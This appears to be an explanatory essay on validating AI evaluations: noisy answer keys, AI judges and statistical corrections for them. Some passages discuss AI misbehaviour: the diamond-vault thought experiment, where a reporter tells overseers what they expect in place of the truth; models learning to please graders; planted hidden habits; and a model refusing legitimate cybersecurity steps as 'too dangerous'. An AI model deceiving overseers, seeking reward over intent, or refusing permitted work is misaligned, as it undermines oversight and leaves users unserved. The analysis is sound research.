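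In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When the researchers divided scoring formats into just two groups, AI judges and everything else, a shared concept no longer predicted more similar rankings. Campbell and Fiske warned about this effect. If two honesty benchmarks agree and both use an AI judge, the agreement may come from the judge.

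Across models, accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason poorly. The result is modest because bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that a stronger correlation with reasoning benchmarks is easy to get, and because general ability may raise scores on both BBQ and the reasoning tests. It still matters because developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

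The method can also support a benchmark. "Over-refusal" benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests, a fault that ordinary refusal benchmarks miss. As the designers expected, models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

A record of what a model did can sometimes show why it got a particular score, which correlations cannot. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses as its worked example a model that scored unexpectedly low on 40 cybersecurity challenges. When the researchers read its transcripts, they found that it had sometimes declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The score reflected willingness as well as skill, which is the second of Messick's faults. An evaluator who treated the score as a measure of skill would underestimate what the model could do for someone who got it to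 cooperate. A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of the refusals, because models refuse in many ways.

### Correct labels for the wrong target

A criterion can mislead even when people record it perfectly. In 1995 the computer scientist Rich Caruana was helping to build models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One algorithm associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived.

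Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to define *target specification bias*, a mismatch between what the labels record and what decision-makers want to know. The deaths were counted correctly, but the labels recorded what happened under the doctors' past decisions. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen if every patient got the same care.

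| | Died under the care they received | Would have died under ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 5% | 20% |
| Other patients | 10% | 10% |

A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients matches the records exactly, but a hospital that relied on it would send home the patients most likely to die at home. Doctors need the model that predicts 20%, even though it looks badly wrong when an evaluator checks it against the records.

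No record exists of what would have happened under different care, so more careful record-keeping would not help. A randomized trial could supply such a record, but only if doctors withheld intensive care from patients they believed to need it. Tal recommends the approach that physicists take with atomic clocks. The second is defined under conditions that no laboratory can create, so physicists vary the density of the caesium atoms in a clock, calculate what its frequency would be at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that calculation in the clock's stated accuracy. A hospital could similarly compare clinics that send different shares of asthma patients to intensive care. The comparison would be fair only if the clinics' patients were otherwise alike, so the hospital would need to state that assumption along with the model's accuracy.

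The bias would be easy to miss in a benchmark. An evaluator who held back some of the patient records and tested the model on them would find the same pattern, because the same doctors had treated those patients.

### The diamond in the vault

Caruana's team found the problem because doctors knew something that was not in the labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which people have no such knowledge.

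An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible set of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted images look best. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the images would look the same. To predict images well, the system may have had to work out what happens in the vault, so it may in some sense "know" about the theft. The researchers want to train a part of the system, the reporter, to tell them.

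The reporter is trained on questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", with answers from people who have looked at the images. But two very different reporters can learn to give those answers. One reports what the system has worked out about the vault, and the other predicts what a person who saw the images would say.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Human label | Reporter that uses what the system worked out | Reporter that predicts the human's answer |
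|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, picture in place | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters score 100% and nobody can tell them apart. If the data include cases like the last one, the wrong reporter scores higher against the labels. A second camera would expose this trick, but a more capable thief could fool both cameras. Christiano and colleagues describe how each of a series of training methods could fail, and leave the problem open.

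Anyone who opens the vault can see whether the diamond is there, so its presence is not a construct. The case is hard because it assumes that nobody can open the vault or observe anything else that a theft would change. A network of predictions would not help then, because it can separate two possibilities only if they lead to a difference that people can record. In practice, evaluators can often run a resource-intensive check on a few cases, and even a few would show which reporter they have if those cases included a successful deception.

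### Planted truth

Researchers can also run a *planted-truth* experiment, in which they deliberately give a model a hidden property and then test whether some method can detect it. For example, they could train ten copies of a medical chatbot to favour one company's painkillers, leave ten others alone, and ask auditors to say which are which. The researchers can score the auditors because they know which copies they trained. The hidden test items in the DeepFact experiment worked the same way, except that researchers planted errors rather than habits.

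Researchers could also plant beliefs in a model to measure a property they did not plant. In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards some of a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce more like them. The model may come to care about pleasing the grader, or about doing what its users and developers want. If the grader rewards what users and developers want, the model behaves the same way in either case, as with the two reporters. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could teach the model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then see which it chooses. They could repeat this with versions of the model from different stages of training.

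The researchers would know which beliefs they had tried to instil, but they would have no answer key for how strongly each version sought reward. They would have to infer that from its choices, so the result would be evidence about a construct. If reinforcement learning teaches models to please graders, later versions should side with the grader more often. Even if they did, the experiment would show which side a model takes once it believes there is a conflict, but not how often it would form that belief by itself.

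A method that detects a property researchers planted in a model may fail on properties that arise in ordinary training, such as a tendency to please graders. If researchers briefly train a chatbot in the single habit of favouring one company's painkiller, a detector could be recognising the brief training instead of the habit. A habit picked up over months, along with everything else the model learned, might leave different traces. The planting can also go wrong, because the chatbot may learn to favour the company only on questions like those in its training. An auditor who reported no general preference would then be right, but she would be marked wrong under the researchers' answer key.

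Evaluators can partly test for this by planting the same property in several ways and checking whether a method that works on one version also works on the others. It may well not, since Gorbett and colleagues' detector of shared errors did much worse on new datasets than on the kinds of data it had trained on. Success on every planted version would still leave natural cases untested. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a crude planted habit is unlikely to find a subtle one.

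### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Nobody can plant the answer to which research project will do most to make AI safe, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences as the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to identify the one the experts preferred in each.

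"The experts" means one expert per pair of proposals. Baig and colleagues included a pair if one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. To estimate how well other people would do, they used scores from two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. These scores matched the label 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

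The labels come from unusually clear cases. Before discussion, when preferences were not filtered for confidence, researchers agreed with preferences from outside their own discussion pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and requiring a wide gap in scores raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to proposals that at least one researcher thought differed a lot. For two proposals picked at random, there may be hardly any shared expert judgement for a model to match.

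The best of the 19 models in the comparison, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. That score could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would also be expected to score about 60%. Some evidence suggests Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and by as much when it scored one proposal at a time.

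Fable 5 also seems to have applied a different standard from the researchers. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave this weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

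The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored within the range that guessing could produce, even though those two are among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. The models that scored near chance may be bad at judging research, or they may apply different standards from the ten researchers. A score far below chance would suggest different standards, because guessing would get about half the pairs right.

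A commenter in a forum discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The published timetable confirms this, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. The labels can therefore serve as a reference for what an experienced safety researcher confidently prefers after ten minutes, but not for which proposal would lead to useful results. Predicting that preference is still useful, because a model that could do it might sort a large pile of proposals before people read the best ones.

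*IdeaTaste* (2026), another benchmark of research judgement, uses a reference that depends less on quick opinions. It gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that researchers published in that area in 2026. The agents fell well short. But published papers record what researchers chose to pursue, given their funding and habits, so this reference has the bias that Tal describes. A good idea that nobody tried would count against the agent that proposed it. To check for this, *IdeaTaste* also had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The ideas that no human paper shared got the lowest ratings, which suggests that most of them were weak and not just neglected, unless the reviewers shared the field's biases.

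To test whether the TASTE labels identify better research, someone would have to carry out both projects in a sample of the pairs. Experts would then have to judge which results had made AI safer, though they could see the results.

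## What can be concluded when the reference is itself partly wrong?

Most references contain some mistakes, so an evaluator needs to know how those mistakes affect a score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them, or 5%, which is at the low end of what auditors have found. If a system is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the key's, it matches the key when both are right (0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931) or both are wrong (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). The system therefore appears to be 93.2% accurate.

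| System | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 95.0% |
| Errs independently of the key | 98% | 93.2% |
| Makes exactly the key's mistakes | 95% | 100% |

The least accurate of the three systems gets the perfect score. On yes-or-no questions, a system outscores one that answers every question correctly whenever more than half of its mistakes are also in the key. A score of 97% is a bad sign on this benchmark because the key is right on only 950 of the 1,000 questions, so a system that matches it on 970 must have given at least 20 wrong answers.

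If an evaluator knows only that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system's true accuracy is still within 5 percentage points of its score, so a score of 93.2% means an accuracy between 88.2% and 98.2% on these questions. Wrong answers in the key can change the gap between two systems by at most 10 points, because each one can mark a right system wrong and a wrong system right. A lead of 12 points is therefore real, but a lead of 2 points between systems near the ceiling may come entirely from errors in the key. If both systems err independently of the key, its errors shrink the gap a little but don't change their order. For example, a system that is right 99% of the time would score 94.1%, still ahead of the system that scored 93.2%.

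Wrong labels can also account for much of a model's apparent error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs. For each of the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. Half of the benchmark has revised labels, and using them raised the best model's score on that half from 62.5% to 70.5%. The models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but they all still scored well below 100%.

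The ranking of systems can reverse completely once they are better than their reference. Suppose an evaluator uses an older model's answers as the key, and that model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Two newer models get the same 90 right. One also gets 4 of the other ten right, and the other gets 8. The model with 94 right answers matches the key on 96 questions, while the model with 98 matches it on only 92. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the order always reverses when every system is right on all the questions the reference gets right. In a more realistic test, they scored ten leading models using Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU, and the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

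### Correcting for known error rates

If an evaluator knows how often an AI judge errs in each direction, she can correct its pass rate. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of right outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works equally well for AI judges:

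true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 62% of a chatbot's answers. The true share of correct answers is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70, or 60%. If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge passes 540 of them and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, for a total of 620, or 62%.

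The raw rate was only 2 points off here, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that an imperfect judge overstates the accuracy of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. This judge fails 10% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so it would pass 34% of the answers from a system that is right 20% of the time, and 86.5% from one that is right 95% of the time. An evaluator can also keep the raw rate and adjust the threshold, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the hospital tolerates at most 5% wrong answers, it should compare this judge's failure rate with 13.5%.

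The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates in the formula, and people usually estimate those from a small labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper then used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. If GPT-5.4 called 10% of a group of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%. But the specificity estimate depends on just three mistakes on the dissimilar pairs. With one mistake the corrected figure would be 10.4%, and with six it would be 4.5%.

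With smaller samples, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The formula also can't recover the true rate when a judge misses every defect. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23, and the corrected rate was still zero or less.

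### Error rates borrowed from another population

Lee and colleagues show that evaluators can safely measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for new systems, which saves the time of labelling a sample for each one, if only the share of right answers changes. The formula does not use the share of right answers in the labelled sample, so a judge tested on a weak system can score a strong one, provided that its error rates on right answers and on wrong answers are the same for both systems.

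Correcting a judge's pass rate for its known error rates requires those rates to hold for the system being evaluated, and they often don't. Suppose a judge normally passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but a new chatbot writes so fluently that the judge passes 40% of its wrong answers. If 60% of the chatbot's answers are right, the judge passes 70% of all its answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 71% right, which is slightly worse than no correction.

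Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
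| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the error larger and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler traces this to the formula's denominator, *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the assumed error rates and the real ones.

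He recommends estimating J separately for each system and checking the difference before sharing error rates. But a small difference does not make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Estimating errors without a gold standard

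Measuring a judge's error rates requires some outputs whose true status is known. Doctors testing for a disease often have no patients whose true status is known, and around 1980 statisticians found ways to estimate a test's error rates without them.

In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by giving both to two populations, where the disease is more common in one than the other. Each person gets one of four combinations of results. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, six in total. There are also six unknowns: how common the disease is in each population, and each test's rates of false positives and false negatives.

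Their example was two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Using results from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri, they estimated that 2.7% of the people in the first group and 71.7% in the second had the disease. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These estimates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that other researchers found when they gave both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. Because all 362 patients were ill, that comparison checks only the estimates of missed cases.

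The equations also have a second solution, in which every sick person is classed as healthy and every healthy person as sick. The test results can't rule it out, just as no consistency check could detect the reversed quiz key. Hui and Walter excluded it by assuming the standard test is better than chance.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had tackled a similar problem with patient records, where several people record the same facts and nobody knows the true ones. Their method alternates between two steps:

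1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct and estimate each rater's error rates from it.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for every item, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method has estimated that Dr Adler labels 95% of answers correctly and Dr Bose and Dr Chen 70% each, and that half the answers are unsafe. Adler calls an answer unsafe and the other two call it safe. If it is unsafe, the chance of these three labels is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855. If it is safe, the chance is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. Adler's label therefore outweighs the other two, and the probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.0245), or 78%.

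### Why independence matters

The method can find the best rater without knowing any true labels because good raters agree with everyone more often. In a simple case, half the answers are unsafe and each doctor is equally accurate on safe and unsafe ones. If the doctors err independently once the true label is fixed, then for any two of them

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × one doctor's accuracy − 1) × (2 × the other's accuracy − 1)

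Three doctors form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. The table shows the solution when Adler's true accuracy is 95% and Bose's and Chen's are both 70%. In the right-hand column, Bose and Chen make exactly the same mistakes because they learned the same outdated guideline.

| | All err independently | Bose and Chen share their mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Adler and Bose agree | 68% | 68% |
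| Adler and Chen agree | 68% | 68% |
| Bose and Chen agree | 58% | 100% |
| **Estimated accuracy of Adler** | **95%** | **68%** |
| **Estimated accuracy of Bose** | **70%** | **100%** |
| **Estimated accuracy of Chen** | **70%** | **100%** |

With shared mistakes, the method ranks the best doctor last and rates the other two as perfect. The equations fit the data exactly in both columns, so the evaluator can't detect the error from the fit. A fourth doctor would add three more pairs and only one more unknown, so a poor fit might then reveal the problem, but not if all four had learned the same guideline. AI judges often share mistakes too, so using this method on a panel of them is risky.

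Hui and Walter thought it was reasonable to assume independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is harder to justify in their own example, which uses two skin tests.

Even raters who have never met may not make errors independently on difficult items, because an ambiguous sentence tends to mislead everyone. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) therefore adds effects for each item, including its difficulty and how easy it is to guess. The original model can still be useful without these effects. According to *Aggregating MA*, it labelled about 93% of one set of sentence pairs correctly, 3 percentage points more than a majority vote.

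### Combining many AI scores with a few human labels

If people can label a random sample of the outputs, an evaluator needs neither known error rates nor independent raters. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the sample to measure the AI judge's average error and then subtracts it:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the sample

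For example, an AI judge passes 62% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. Doctors label a random 200 of them and pass 60.5%, while the judge passes 63% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 2.5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 62 − 2.5 = 59.5%.

The same sum can be written as 60.5 − 1, which is the doctors' figure minus 1 percentage point. The judge passed 1 point more of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than average. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies this adjustment by a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the doctors'. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the weight here is about 0.7, and the estimate becomes 59.8%. For a useless judge, the weight is near zero, and the estimate is essentially the doctors' figure.

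The next table compares the methods for this judge when doctors label 200 random answers and the judge scores an unlimited number. It shows approximate 95% margins of error.

| Method | System right 60% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±6.8 points | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 points | ±2.7 points |

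With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the judge adds nothing for the weaker system and doubles the margin for the stronger one. Lee and colleagues work out when that correction beats using human labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right more than about 85% of the time to help at all. If it is right 90% of the time, it helps only for systems that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

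*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan-Gladen. But prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the same population as the outputs being evaluated. Suppose the hospital labelled an old sample in which half the answers were right, and the judge was 5 points too generous on it. A new system is right 95% of the time, and the judge passes 86.5% of its answers. Subtracting the 5 points measured on the old sample gives 81.5%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 95%. An evaluator with a fresh random sample should therefore prefer PPI++, but Rogan-Gladen is better if she has only old labels and good reason to think the judge's error rates have not changed.

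PPI++ did better than the alternatives in Fiedler's biology comparison, but not well. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval started at 5.9, which excluded the correct value.

### The limit on what AI judges can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels an AI judge can replace. If the judge's scores are correct no more often than the system's outputs are, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to yes-or-no scores and random samples, however many outputs the judge scores.

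How far a judge reduces the need for human labels depends on the correlation r between its verdicts and the truth. With the judge's verdicts added, a set of human labels is as informative as a set at most 1 / (1 − r²) times as large. Dorner and colleagues show that under their condition r² cannot exceed one half, so the factor is at most 2.

The r² is often much lower. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge in the table above scores them. It fails 40 of the 50 wrong answers but also 95 right ones, so most of the answers it fails are right. Here r² is about 0.2, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate about as precise as 250 human labels alone.

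A judge's high rate of agreement with the truth does not guarantee that the evaluator will need fewer human labels, because agreement can arise by chance. A judge that passed 95% of this system's answers at random would agree with the truth about 90% of the time, but the evaluator would need as many human labels as without the judge.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with models from 2023 and 2024, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem is about how a judge compares with the system it scores, so it applies equally to the newest models, including the strongest one, whose developers have no stronger judge to use.

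The limit on this factor can be higher when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a judge compares an answer with a worked solution. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Judges that give a probability instead of a verdict also did somewhat better in the experiments, though the factor stayed below 2 when the system was stronger than its judge.

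Work from 2026 mostly makes better use of the labels and relaxes assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets evaluators choose the next pair of models to compare based on earlier votes, which standard prediction-powered inference does not allow. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels a given precision requires. It advises against replacing experts with AI judges where ratings involve normative judgement, as in safety assessment.

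All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If the hospital's doctors mark an outdated painkiller dose as correct, prediction-powered inference will move the AI judge's score towards their mistake.

### One experiment, two sets of expert labels

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, November 2026) scored the same human decisions against two expert references. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier's advice and once without, at least four weeks apart. The classifier was deliberately mediocre and matched the public labels on 70% of the images.

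AI advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the public labels, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002). The researchers then had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images without seeing those labels. This panel placed 23 of the 50 images in an indeterminate grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%. This gain was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178), but it was in two secondary ones.

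| Images and labels | Odds ratio for a correct answer with AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| All 50, public labels | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| The 27 clear images, panel's labels | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| The 27 clear images, public labels | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| The 23 indeterminate images, public labels | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| All 50, panel's labels, indeterminate counted as healthy | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50, panel's labels, indeterminate counted as diseased | 1.11 | 0.271 |

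An odds ratio of 1 means that the advice made no difference. On the 27 clear images, the public labels and the panel's labels give nearly the same result, so the gain shrank mainly because the researchers left out the other 23. The advice had seemed most helpful on the images that the panel could not classify. The last two rows show the effect of relabelling alone, because they keep all 50 images and change only the labels.

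Baltay and colleagues conclude that the result was unstable across two expert references, not that either reference was correct. The study does not show that the AI advice was useless, because the 95% interval for the panel's odds ratio (0.93 to 1.45) includes the original 1.23. It also does not show that the panel was right, since its three members had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.18 on the full five-grade scale before discussion and gave higher grades on average than the public labels.

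Secondary findings were even less stable. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate under the public labels, but under the panel's labels the association reversed and was no longer significant. An evaluator with two defensible references can score everything against both, as these researchers did, and rely only on conclusions that hold under both.

### What a report should state about its reference

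Readers can do this only if a report describes its reference. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed practitioners for *Evaluation Cards*, which lists what should accompany a published result at five stages of an evaluation. The table applies those stages to the reference and adds details recommended by Fiedler and by Baltay and colleagues.

| Stage | What to state about the reference |
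|---|---|
| Design | The property it stands for, and the evidence that it does |
| Before execution | Who or what produced it, how far raters agreed before any discussion, how they handled unclear cases, and any AI judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system |
| Execution | The exact judge, instructions and version of the key |
| Lifecycle | Who maintains it, and whether others can inspect the labels |
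| Reporting and publication | Whether scores are raw or corrected, by which method, and which sources of uncertainty the margin includes |

Current practice is far from this. Reuel and colleagues applied their framework to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items they checked. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases.

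The hospital could meet most of these requirements in a paragraph. It would say that an AI judge passed 62% of 10,000 answers, that doctors passed 60.5% of a random 200, and that combining the two gives 59.8%, plus or minus about 5 points. It should add that the doctors all trained under the same guideline and that nobody followed up the patients, because the 5-point margin does not account for a mistake that all the doctors share.
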